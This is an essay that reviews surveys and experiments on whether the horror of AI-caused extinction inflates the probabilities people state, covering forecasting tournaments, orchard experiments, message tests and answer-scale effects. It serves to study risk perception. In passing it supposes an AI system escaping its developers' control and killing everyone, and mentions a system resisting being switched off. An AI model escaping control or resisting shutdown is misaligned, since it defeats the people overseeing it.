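# Does the severity of AI catastrophe inflate the probabilities people give it? The evidence

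## What the claim says and what would test it

Surveys and forecasting tournaments now regularly ask people how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction. The answers differ widely, even among people who have thought hard about the question. Two groups answered it in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes both groups. Domain experts were recruited for their specialist knowledge of the risk in question, while superforecasters were generalists with a record of accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years. The median domain expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, roughly an eighth of that.

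One suspicion about numbers like 3% is that the horror of extinction inflates them. A person who pictures everyone dead may give a higher probability than they would give to an equally well-supported event with milder consequences. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, and a stated credence is the number they report. A severity effect is a rise in the stated probability of an event caused by how bad its consequences are, with the evidence held fixed, and most of the difficulty in testing for one is meeting that last condition.

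Standard decision theory treats how likely an outcome is and how bad it is as separate. In *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, a doctoral thesis in psychology, Harris (2009) uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Getting wet counts as −100, carrying the umbrella counts as −10, and the chance of rain is 30%. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.3 × (−100) = −30, which is worse than −10, so carrying it is the better choice. If the rain would also ruin a suit, so that getting wet counts as −500, the expected value of going without falls to −150. The case for the umbrella is then much stronger, but the chance of rain is still 30%.

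So severity can rightly change what people do without changing what they believe. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, bases a rule of risk management on this: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is more than 30,000 times that rate, so someone who accepts Price's rule doesn't need to inflate the probability to worry.

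Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) describe a different failing in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*. They argue that when a danger is frightening enough, people neglect its probability and exaggerate the benefits of any measure against it. Someone in that state might pay much the same for protection whether the probability was 3% or 0.38%. This may well be a mistake in how they use the probability, but their estimate of it need not have changed.

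### The orchard experiments

The clearest evidence that severity can raise a probability estimate comes from *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009). Participants saw grids of 2,236 coloured cells, each representing a tree in an imaginary orchard. Grey trees bore good apples and yellow trees bore bad ones. Some participants were told that the bad apples tasted sour. Others were told that they were fatally poisonous and that the farmer's young daughter often picked fruit there. Both groups saw the same three grids, in which yellow trees made up less than 5%, half, and more than 90% of the orchard. For each grid, everyone estimated the chance that the daughter, picking at random, would take a bad apple. Counting the cells would have taken far too long, so they had to judge by eye.

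Of the 100 people who took part online, 73 passed the checks. Those who read about poison gave higher estimates at all three levels (F(1, 71) = 7.36, p < .01). Chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in a hundred. An exact repeat with 100 usable participants gave the same result, and so did a larger run with new colours, new proportions and tighter wording. The tighter wording mattered because only the poison story in the original version had a pesticide and a worried father, so the two stories differed in more than the deadliness of the fruit.

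The effect is small. Severity accounted for about 9% of the relevant variation between people in the original run, 4% in the repeat and 2% in the run with tighter wording. The reported test statistics imply an average gap of about five percentage points in the original and about three in the other two.

The effect also disappears under some conditions. Harris's thesis includes two experiments that the journal article left out. A bomber low on fuel must release its bomb somewhere inside a circle on a map, and the bomb will explode unless it lands in the river. The land is either a city whose inhabitants would all die or empty fields. With 61 usable participants, there was no detectable difference between the two versions. Harris then added a grid to the map, in case the orchard effect had depended on countable cells, and again found no detectable difference with another 110 people. Samples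 of that size could miss an effect as small as the weakest orchard result. Still, the death of a whole city is the gravest outcome in the series, so if severity alone raised people's estimates, one would expect to see it here.

Harris attributes the effect to control, meaning that someone can still act on the estimate. In that case, an estimate that is too low may lead to a death, while one that is too high leads to some worry or an unnecessary fence, so people tend to err on the high side. When nobody can act, an error in either direction does no harm, and people have no reason to skew the estimate.

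To test this, Harris and colleagues reused the poisonous-apple scenario and varied only the farmer's options. Some participants read that he had run out of ways to keep his daughter away from the trees. Others read that he was considering an electric fence and wanted their estimate to help him decide. The people advising on the fence gave higher estimates, except for the grid that was nearly all yellow. When the farmer could do nothing, the estimates for poisonous apples were statistically indistinguishable from the earlier estimates for sour ones. Fear alone doesn't explain this well, since the apples are equally deadly in both versions.

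A last experiment tested the idea with a training site for Royal Air Force pilots, where debris might fall on a dense town or on wasteland. Severity raised estimates when the air force was still choosing a site and had asked for the number, but made no detectable difference when the site was already settled. However, the standard test of whether control changes the effect of severity was not significant, and the support comes from comparisons the researchers had planned in advance. Harris thinks the evidence suggests that severity changes what people believe and not only what they report, but calls the question hard to decide.

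Later work suggests that the effect is more general and harder to explain. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, gave 389 people in the United States two new stories. In one, four throws of a die either determined whether someone lost $100 or had no consequences. In the other, a container fell at random on a map and could either poison a city's drinking water, killing thousands, or slightly change its taste. Participants gave higher estimates for the bad outcomes (F(1, 385) = 9.87, p < .01). Neither story gave them an explicit decision to base on their estimates, so the result conflicts with a strict reading of the control account, which predicts a weak or absent effect.

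Professional training does not obviously remove the effect either. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (2024) covers Southeast Asian forecasters who issue warnings about the impact of bad weather. The severity of the impact influenced which likelihood categories they chose. They seemed unaware of this influence, although the study was not designed to test awareness closely.

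It is unclear how much of this carries over to a 3% estimate of extinction. The orchard scale ran from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, so the whole gap between 0.38% and 3% would fit inside its first step. If severity adds a fixed three points to any estimate, it could account for the entire expert figure. If it instead multiplies estimates, for example by raising 13% to 16%, it would raise 0.38% to only about 0.47% and leave nearly all of the gap unexplained. We can't tell from the orchard data which is right. Even when the apples were only sour and fewer than one tree in twenty was yellow, the average estimate was 13%, so people overestimate small chances on a scale like this regardless of how bad the outcome is.

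### Four ingredients of a catastrophic framing

Outside the laboratory, people read about AI extinction in articles, open letters and survey questions. A catastrophic framing is any presentation that mentions extinction or mass death before or while people judge a probability. Such a framing can change their estimate in at least four ways, which are easy to confuse.

Severity comes first because it is the only factor the suspicion is about. Changing sour to poisonous while keeping the grid the same changes only severity.

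Most messages about extinction also contain information or arguments. An article might explain why a capable system could resist being switched off, or mention that well-known researchers are worried. A reader who then raises their probability may be right to, because they may have learned something. Even a bare survey question gives some information, since people seldom ask strangers about possibilities that nobody takes seriously. An experiment that compares people who read such an article with people who read nothing will therefore measure the combined effect of the arguments and the horror.

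The wording of the event can also change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, gave each participant one of three similar questions about extinction. One was about future AI advances in general, another was about human inability to control advanced AI, and the third set a limit of 100 years. The median for each question was either 5% or 10%. All three covered extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", a broader event that should get a higher probability than extinction alone.

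The effect of a scenario's detail can also be confused with the effect of its severity. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes a Cold War experiment with professional forecasters. Some rated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others rated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and relations would break off. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although adding a condition can never make an event more probable. Yudkowsky takes this to show that detail makes a story seem more plausible. But the added detail, an invasion, also makes the story graver, so anyone looking for a severity effect could easily claim to have found one here.

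Lastly, the answer scale, the form in which a person gives the probability (such as a percentage or "1 in X"), can pull answers towards the numbers it displays. Psychologists call this anchoring. If the options jump from 0% to 5%, someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand has to either answer 0% or overstate it fiftyfold, and either error would come from the scale rather than from dread.

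### Why "extinction" against "catastrophe" is no test

There is a tempting shortcut: ask about two outcomes of different severity and see which gets the higher number. The XPT seems to allow it, because it asked about catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, as well as about extinction, a fall of the population below 5,000. The trouble is that extinction is contained in catastrophe. To fall from eight billion to 5,000 by 2100, humanity would have to lose more than half its number every five years on average. So, for any one cause,

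P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given catastrophe),

and since the last term cannot exceed 1, a coherent person must give extinction the lower number or at most an equal one, however frightened they are. Suppose the evidence supports 6% for catastrophe and 2% for extinction, and dread then inflates the extinction answer by half, to 3%. The graver outcome still gets the smaller number. Somebody comparing the two answers would conclude that severity does nothing, or even that it lowers estimates, when by construction it has raised one of them by half.

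Comparing events that do not overlap is hardly better, because very bad events tend to be rarer than mildly bad ones. Harris discusses a reanalysis of old medical data in which radiographers overestimated the chance that a growth was a malignant tumour. Dread could explain this, but so could rarity, because malignant tumours were also the rarer diagnosis and people generally overestimate the chance of rare events.

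Letting people judge severity for themselves doesn't test the claim either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which pools the judgments of 272 experts, had them rate AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). These ratings are useful for setting priorities, but they can't show whether severity inflates probability estimates, because the experts chose the severity levels themselves. If people who think a risk is more severe also think it more likely, both opinions could easily come from a single view of the technology.

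### The clean test

A proper test would keep one event the same while varying its consequences, as in the orchard case. Loss of control over an AI system is a natural candidate for that event. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise separates the likelihood of a harmful event from its severity, and treats loss of control as an event whose severity could reach extinction.

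Suppose a study asks for the probability that a particular AI system escapes its developers' control before a given date. Every participant reads the same description of the system, its safeguards and the reasons for and against expecting an escape. Participants are then randomly assigned to read either that the escaped system wastes computing time until engineers switch it off or that it kills everyone. All participants use the same scale to estimate the probability of the escape itself, not of an escape followed by deaths, which would be a narrower event. With enough participants, a difference between the two groups' average estimates can only come from the consequences they read about.

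Even this test could go wrong, because participants might treat the consequences as evidence about how likely the system is to escape. They might assume that a system that kills everyone is cleverer than one that wastes electricity, and so might find it easier to escape, or that its developers would guard it better. The description would therefore have to give the system the same abilities and guards in both versions, and vary only something outside it, such as what the neighbouring machines control. The scale would need room for estimates below 1%. Given the orchard result, it would also be worth randomly varying whether anyone will use the estimate to decide about shutting the system down.

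No published experiment on AI appears to have done this, though an obscure one may exist. It would not be expensive to run on the public. Running it on domain experts would be harder, because reliably detecting an effect as small as the one in the orchard study takes several hundred people, and the number of experts is limited.

### What to look for instead

Without the clean test, we can only ask what the other evidence should look like if severity does inflate estimates. A severity effect that was equally strong in everyone would raise both XPT medians but would not explain the gap between them. To explain the gap, the effect would have to be stronger in domain experts than in superforecasters. That is possible, because on Harris's account people give higher estimates when those estimates may guide a decision, and someone who works on preventing a disaster has more reason to think theirs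 might than a generalist answering one question among dozens.

If severity explains the gap between experts and superforecasters, the gap should be large on grave outcomes, such as extinction, and small on harmless ones, such as the year an AI system reaches some technical milestone. Large gaps on harmless questions would count against this explanation, because severity could not have caused them. The predicted pattern would support it only weakly, because the two groups might agree about the technology but disagree about whether it leads to disaster for reasons other than its severity. That would also produce gaps only on the grave questions.

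The low estimates could also be the biased ones. Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it, just as residents of flood plains treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. If superforecasters did this and experts did not, the gap between them would again appear on extinction and disappear on milestones, so bias in either group could produce the same pattern.

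Extinction kills everyone whether the cause is AI or an engineered virus, so a pure severity effect should inflate the probabilities people give to both. If experts and superforecasters disagree far more about AI than about other causes of extinction, something besides severity must explain the difference. A severity effect should also mean that a passage that dwells on mass death raises readers' probability estimates, even if it gives no reason to expect those deaths.

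## Experiments that show people messages about AI extinction

Several teams have shown people headlines, videos or arguments about AI extinction and then asked how dangerous they think AI is. Most of the messages made people rate AI as more dangerous, as one would expect if severity inflates estimates. But the messages also contained information, which could also explain this. People can also change their answers without learning anything, perhaps because the speaker is famous or because they can guess which answer the researchers hope for.

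### Headlines about catastrophe

The largest of these studies was designed to answer a different question: whether talk about extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, as critics say it does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance, with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second had 3,000, half of them in the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800, all in the United States.

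One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing style.

In the first experiment, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing the described issue", a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. They came to suspect that this measure mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so they added a separate question for each, answered from 1 to 10. Participants rated how likely it was that each outcome "will occur within the next ten years". They also answered the question "How significant would be the impact of each outcome, if it were to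 occur?"

Participants rated likelihood in a separate question, but on a ten-point scale rather than as a probability. Someone who moved from 3 to 4 might have gone from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 30%.

The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the range of the five-point scale. Both increases remained statistically significant after correction for the 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. The third experiment also asked about capability on a ten-point scale. Ratings on that scale rose by 0.31 points, only about 3% of its range, and the increase was not significant after the correction (adjusted p = 0.25).

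The results for immediate harms were more mixed. The same catastrophic headlines raised AI's rated capability to cause these harms by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, but the increase in the third was not statistically significant after correction. The rated likelihood of immediate harms rose by 0.36 in the second experiment (adjusted p = 0.37) and by 0.07 in the third (adjusted p = 0.71). Their rated impact fell by 0.42 in the second and rose by 0.11 in the third, and neither change was statistically significant after correction. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms.

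The article plots each group's ratings of how likely existential outcomes are, but it gives no regression result for the effect of the catastrophic headlines on those ratings, which would matter most here. Its clearest result comes from the capability question, which the researchers themselves thought mixed likelihood with impact. A participant whom the headlines convinced that an AI catastrophe would be worse, but no more probable, could have given a higher answer to that question. The data are public, so somebody could run the missing comparison.

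Even that comparison might be weak evidence about the effect of severity. Participants rated the impact of existential outcomes about the same as that of immediate harms. It is hard to know what they meant by this, but if they really saw human extinction as no worse than misinformation, the headlines exposed them to little extra severity.

### Percentages before and after a message

Other studies did ask for a percentage. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, recruited 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands for a study by Alexia Georgiadis. Each estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next century, before and after reading an article or watching a video. According to the Observatory's *Paper Summary* (2023), the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 points more than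 articles did. In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans, showing each of seven new items to 50 people, and the averages rose by 4 to 11 points.

These are large rises, but neither study had a control group. People who give a number, watch a video called "LAST WARNING" and are then asked for the number again can probably tell which way the researchers expect it to go, and this may affect their answers.

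Every before-and-after study of this kind has another problem. The question named extinction both times, so anything severity adds to an estimate just because the question is about everyone dying was already in the first answer. A later rise can reflect severity only if the message made extinction feel worse than it had a few minutes earlier. The size of the rise therefore can't show whether severity inflated the first answer.

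AI Impacts, the group behind the large surveys of AI researchers, ran something closer to a controlled test in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024). Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, leads to extinction or substantial disempowerment, then read one of eleven short arguments and answered again. Ten were real arguments for AI risk. The eleventh was also introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only said that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

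In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The real arguments raised estimates by an average of about 1.3 percentage points, from a starting average of 24%. Only two of the real arguments were worse than the music argument at getting people to raise their estimates. People also found the music argument one of the three most compelling. Some of the changes may therefore come from answering the same question twice, or from reading an introduction that mentions a threat to humanity, rather than from the arguments.

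AI Impacts describes this as a small and scrappy poll without careful analysis, and the individual answers support this description. One participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. If the 500 people were spread evenly, each argument had about 45 readers, so the ranking of the arguments is imprecise.

Still, fear alone does not easily explain one of the poll's results. In a smaller first round, AI Impacts showed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall, even though the outcome described was just as terrible. Forty people is a small sample, and severity could have raised estimates slightly in both versions without showing up in the comparison. But readers were at least responding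 to the content, since they gave lower estimates when they also saw counterarguments.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, which is surprising if people simply defer to authority. A reader of the post suggested that this was because the argument mentioned 5% as an example of what experts believe. The median starting estimate was 11%, so at least half of the participants started above the experts' number and had a reason to lower their estimates, even after reading that experts take extinction seriously.

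### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the highest estimates in this group of studies. They come from a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better able to understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

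About 180 people came, and the researchers could match both surveys for 89 of them. The main question was the AI researcher survey's question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with the added assumption that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% before the event to 60–80% after it. Kestin and Soares report these as 50% and 70%, the midpoints of the ranges.

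The median makes the change look bigger than it was, because with ranges this wide it can only move a whole range at a time. The average rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range again, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

The less people had heard about the subject, the more likely they were to go up. Among the 15 who had heard only a little, 60% went up and nobody went down. Among the 31 with moderate familiarity, 39% went up and 10% went down, and among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% went up and 3% went down. Of the 10 self-described experts, none went up and two went down. Two people are too few to establish that experts moved down at all (p = 0.25), but the decline in upward moves with familiarity is fairly strong across the whole audience (rank correlation −0.38, p < 0.001).

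Either learning or fright could explain this pattern, since newcomers had the most to learn from the talk and had also had the least time to get used to the idea of everyone dying. Kestin and Soares lean towards learning, and they point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. But nothing in the survey suggests that fright would have made people less confident.

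The estimates people gave before the talk don't settle the question either. They had no significant relation to familiarity, although if the arguments work, one might expect people who had already heard them to start higher. The likely reason is that newcomers who attend a talk about a book with that title are more worried than other newcomers. By contrast, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned.

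Self-selection also limits the study's other findings. The audience started at around 50%, whereas the median AI researcher had answered 5% to the original wording. There was no control group, and one of the two researchers had given the talk they were evaluating. The survey was anonymous, which helps, but people may still feel some pressure to agree with someone they have just listened to for an hour.

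The 70% also assumes that nobody restrains the companies, so it isn't an estimate of the overall chance of disaster. Suppose someone thinks disaster is 70% likely without restraint and 10% likely with it, and gives restraint a 50% chance. Their overall estimate would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. A headline that gave the 70% without its condition would overstate their view considerably.

### Concern and probability can move apart

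If fear pushed probabilities up, more alarming messages should generally raise people's estimates more. Participants in the second study by the Existential Risk Observatory also rated their concern from 0 to 10 before and after seeing the messages, which allows a rough check.

| News item | Rise in average stated chance of extinction (points) | Rise in average concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
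| CNN, with Stuart Russell | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 4 | 0.9 |

The two articles in Time raised concern equally, but one raised the stated probability nearly three times as much as the other. The Fox News video raised concern the least, yet it raised the probability about as much as The Economist did. Across the seven items, the correlation between the increase in concern and the increase in stated probability is only about 0.3. I wouldn't rely on this much, because there are only seven items with fifty people for each, and a few large jumps can shift the averages. But it doesn't support the idea that the probability people state simply rises with their concern.

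People's alarm doesn't follow the size of the harm very closely either. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues had 1,794 people read short stories about harms such as deepfakes and AI-designed chemical weapons. Some stories followed a single victim, and others gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Both kinds raised concern, but the stories about a single victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The study measured only concern, so it doesn't show whether estimates of probability would have moved the same way.

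People sometimes cite a message test by campaigners as a sign that the risk of extinction doesn't move the public much. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

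This is very weak evidence of how probable people think extinction is. Someone might put the chance at 10% and still think a petition is pointless, or put it at 0.1% and sign anyway. The method also only ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether any of them had more effect than no message at all.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that frightening messages might lower estimates because reminders of death make people defensive, and defensive people dismiss what they have heard. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. The rise in capability ratings that Hoes and Gilardi found suggests that people don't usually dismiss such messages, at least when they are headlines.

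### Experiments that come closer to severity

Two experiments on human extinction from any cause bear more directly on the question. Both are in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026).

In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, researchers tried to make the severity of extinction more apparent. Half of the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be before society should make it the highest priority. Then all participants answered the same question about a risk that would kill all of humanity. Considering the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. This result reflects Price's rule rather than a severity effect.

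At the end, everyone also estimated the actual chance of extinction this century. The experiment therefore had random assignment, a change in how severe extinction seemed and a stated probability, but the article doesn't report whether the two groups' estimates differed. Their data are public too, and checking would be an easy way to learn something about severity effects, although answering an extra percentage question first could shift later answers through anchoring alone.

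The other experiment gave some of its 568 participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. They practised separately estimating how likely an event was and how bad it would be, then multiplying the two. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% among those without training.

A severity effect would explain this. If people normally give extinction a higher probability because it is so bad, teaching them to judge probability and severity separately should lower the probability they give. The training also taught that an unlikely risk can deserve priority when the stakes are high, so anyone who had been giving a high number to express how much extinction matters no longer needed to. For those people, the training would have changed the probability they reported but not what they believed.

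The result could have more mundane explanations, though. One training example was an unlikely volcanic eruption, which may have drawn later answers towards low numbers. Fifteen minutes of practice may also make people more careful with percentages in general. The control group's 12% looks high, because untrained Americans in two of the other surveys by Coleman and colleagues gave a median of 5%, the same as the trained group here. A control group that practised with percentages but never multiplied them by stakes would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

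Researchers can also vary the tone of a message. In a student experiment with 1,200 Americans, some read an article about AI catastrophe that covered only the dangers, and others read a version made more hopeful by describing promising work on reducing the risk. The frightening version raised perceived risk more, and the fear participants reported accounted for much of the difference. But promising work on reducing the risk is a good reason to give a lower estimate, so the comparison again mixes the effect of information with the effect of feeling.

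### The comparison that is missing

To separate the effect of fright from the effect of argument, an experiment needs to test each separately. One group would read a passage focused on the deaths, with no reasons to expect them. A second would read the reasons in dry language, with no description of the deaths. A third would read both, and a control group would read a neutral passage about AI of the same length.

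Suppose the average estimate was 10% in the control group, 11% among people shown only a description of the deaths, 14% among those shown only the arguments, and 15% among those shown both. Fright would then account for about one point of the five-point rise and the arguments for about four. If the average among people shown only the deaths were 14% instead, the suspicion that severity inflates estimates would look much stronger.

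Even a passage with no arguments gives readers some information, as a bare survey question does. Giving every group the same statement about who is worried would reduce this problem. To separate the effect of information from that of mere persuasion, a study would also have to compare a sound argument with an equally fluent but empty one. The music argument roughly served this purpose.

None of these experiments had a group that read about the deaths without the reasons. Hoes and Gilardi had enough participants for one, with 4,800 in their last experiment alone, and their headlines about immediate harms would have controlled for the effect of reading bad news about AI. But their catastrophic headlines also made claims about what AI might do, which readers could have taken as evidence. The clean test would avoid this problem because every participant would read the same reasons.

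## Experiments that change the question or the answer scale

Researchers can also test for an effect of dread without giving people anything to read except the question. They vary a few words, or the form of the answer, and see whether the estimates change. In July 2018 an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, ran a small test of this kind with 395 paid survey-takers in the United States on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some estimated the chance that humans will "go extinct" and others the chance that humans will "be wiped out". Everyone typed a percentage for the next 50, 100 and 500 years, in random order.

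*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports that the two phrases made no significant difference. With both groups combined, the medians were 1% for 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years.

This is weak evidence about severity, because everyone dies under both phrasings. "Wiped out" sounds more violent, so the comparison tests tone at most. It also suggests an outside cause, which might lead some people to leave out a slow decline in births. That would lower their estimates and could hide a small rise from the harsher tone.

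The sample was also so small that the study could easily have missed an effect the size of the one in the orchard experiments, where severity moved estimates by three to five percentage points. Answers to the 100-year question had a standard deviation of 23 points. If half the participants saw each phrase, the averages would have had to differ by about 4.5 points to be statistically significant.

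Participants in the same study also rated, from 0 to 10, how much the government should prioritise preventing extinction. If people gave high probabilities mainly to express how much extinction matters to them, their probabilities and priority ratings should be closely correlated. The correlations were only 0.18 to 0.19, so each answer accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other. A single rating on a vague scale is a noisy measure, which weakens any correlation, but the result still counts a little against this explanation.

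The medians look like round-number guesses. They were 1% for 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years. That implies a risk of about 4% in the second half of the first century and about 4% in each later century, so the second fifty years would be about as dangerous as each whole century after them. Someone could have a theory that predicts this, and medians from three questions don't have to describe any one person. But 49 participants volunteered that they rarely or never think about human extinction, and it seems more likely that 1, 5 and 20 simply felt about right.

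### Percentages and "1 in X"

If people choose a number because it feels about right, the numbers they are offered should strongly affect their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found this effect when it asked the public the XPT's extinction questions. Its first survey asked 912 college graduates for percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

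In a follow-up, the Institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities and asked them to estimate the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X". The examples included the chance that a coin lands tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

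The first median, 5%, is 750,000 times the second, 1 in 15 million. For AI, the ratio is 600,000 (2% against 1 in 30 million). The median respondent rated human extinction about 15,000 times as likely as dying from lightning when answering in percentages, but one-fiftieth as likely when answering in odds.

Extinction was just as bad in both surveys, so its severity can't explain the difference between them. The result also rules out severity adding a fixed few percentage points to every estimate. The orchard experiments had left that possibility open, and it could have accounted for all of the experts' 3%. But an answer of 1 in 15 million is less than a hundred-thousandth of one percentage point, so nobody who gave it can have added three points. If severity does add a few points, it must do so only when people answer in percentages, which would make it look more like a habit in using the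 scale than a change in belief. Severity could still multiply estimates on both scales. If dread doubled everyone's number, the medians without it would have been 2.5% and 1 in 30 million, and neither survey could have detected the doubling.

The follow-up changed two things at once, either of which could have lowered the answers. It replaced percentages with odds, and it gave examples of rare events that the first survey hadn't mentioned. People mostly see "1 in X" used for lotteries and freak accidents, and percentages used for weather forecasts and election polls. The examples would have pulled answers towards very small numbers on any scale.

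Four groups would be enough to separate the effect of the examples from that of the scale. Two would answer in percentages and two in odds. In each pair, one group would see only common events, such as rolling a five with a die, and the other would also see the lightning and presidency examples, written as 0.0003% and 0.00001% for the people answering in percentages. If the rare examples lowered answers to millionths on both scales, the examples would be responsible. If answers in odds fell that low even when people saw only dice and coins, the scale would be responsible.

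Even then it would be hard to know which answers to believe. The examples of rare events may anchor people to numbers lower than they mean. They may also help people understand how much probabilities below 1% can differ. Someone who has just seen that lightning kills one person in 300,000 has a better idea of what a small probability looks like than someone given only an empty percentage box. But 1 in 30 million is an extraordinarily confident answer about a technology that is changing quickly, and probably few of the respondents had grounds for that much confidence.

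### What people do near the bottom of a scale

The answers to the 2018 study show that a percentage scale works badly for small chances, even when people can type any number. For the chance of extinction in the next 50 years, 34% of participants typed 0, 19% typed 1, and only 5% typed anything in between. Some of the zeros may come from people who think extinction is impossible, but *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* suggests that many come from rounding to the nearest whole number. A reader of the study similarly suggested that a person who thinks extinction is "very unlikely" may enter 1% because it feels like the bottom of the scale.

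Other surveys gave people a list of options, so no one could give a probability below the lowest one. Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia in 2013, and their lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". They labelled 2 in 10 "Slight possibility". A person who thought extinction had a slight chance, and picked the option whose words fitted best, was recorded as answering 20%.

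In Randle and Eckersley's survey, 24% of people put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more. In the 2018 study, where people typed their own numbers, 13% did. Randle and Eckersley had asked about humans being "wiped out", which is partly why the later study tested that phrase, but it had no detectable effect. The answer options and their labels more likely explain the difference, although the two surveys also differed in year and country.

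Spencer Greenberg's surveys of 2017 had the opposite design. He also used Mechanical Turk, but he offered eighteen options, six of them below 1%, for the chance of extinction within 50 years. Two of his samples, each of more than 200 people, answered a question with identical wording. The median was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other. (*Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, which reports these figures, gives the lower one as 0.0001% elsewhere, so the ratio is either 100,000 or 10,000.)

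The same wording can produce a gap that large even if neither group was much more worried than the other. Suppose about half of all people choose one of the tiniest options, about half choose 1% or more, and hardly anyone chooses the options in between. In a sample of 200, chance will often shift a share by three or four percentage points. If 47% of one sample and 53% of the next choose a tiny option, the median drops from 1% to one of the tiny values. Greenberg's results fit this explanation, because his averages stayed between 11% and 18% across his studies while the medians varied widely.

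The same thing could exaggerate the change in the XPT's public surveys. Some of the fall in the median from 5% to 1 in 15 million could come from people who first said 0% or 1% and could now give the tiny number they meant, while many people with high answers kept them high. The typical person who first said 5% may therefore not have later said 1 in 15 million. We would need to compare each person's two answers to know how many moved from several per cent to millionths.

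### Whether researchers who answer 5% mean it

AI researchers may do the same thing when they answer in percentages. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites the XPT's public surveys as an extreme example of how the form of a question can change the answer, and acknowledges that its own participants might show a similar effect to some extent. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, discusses this concern at more length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

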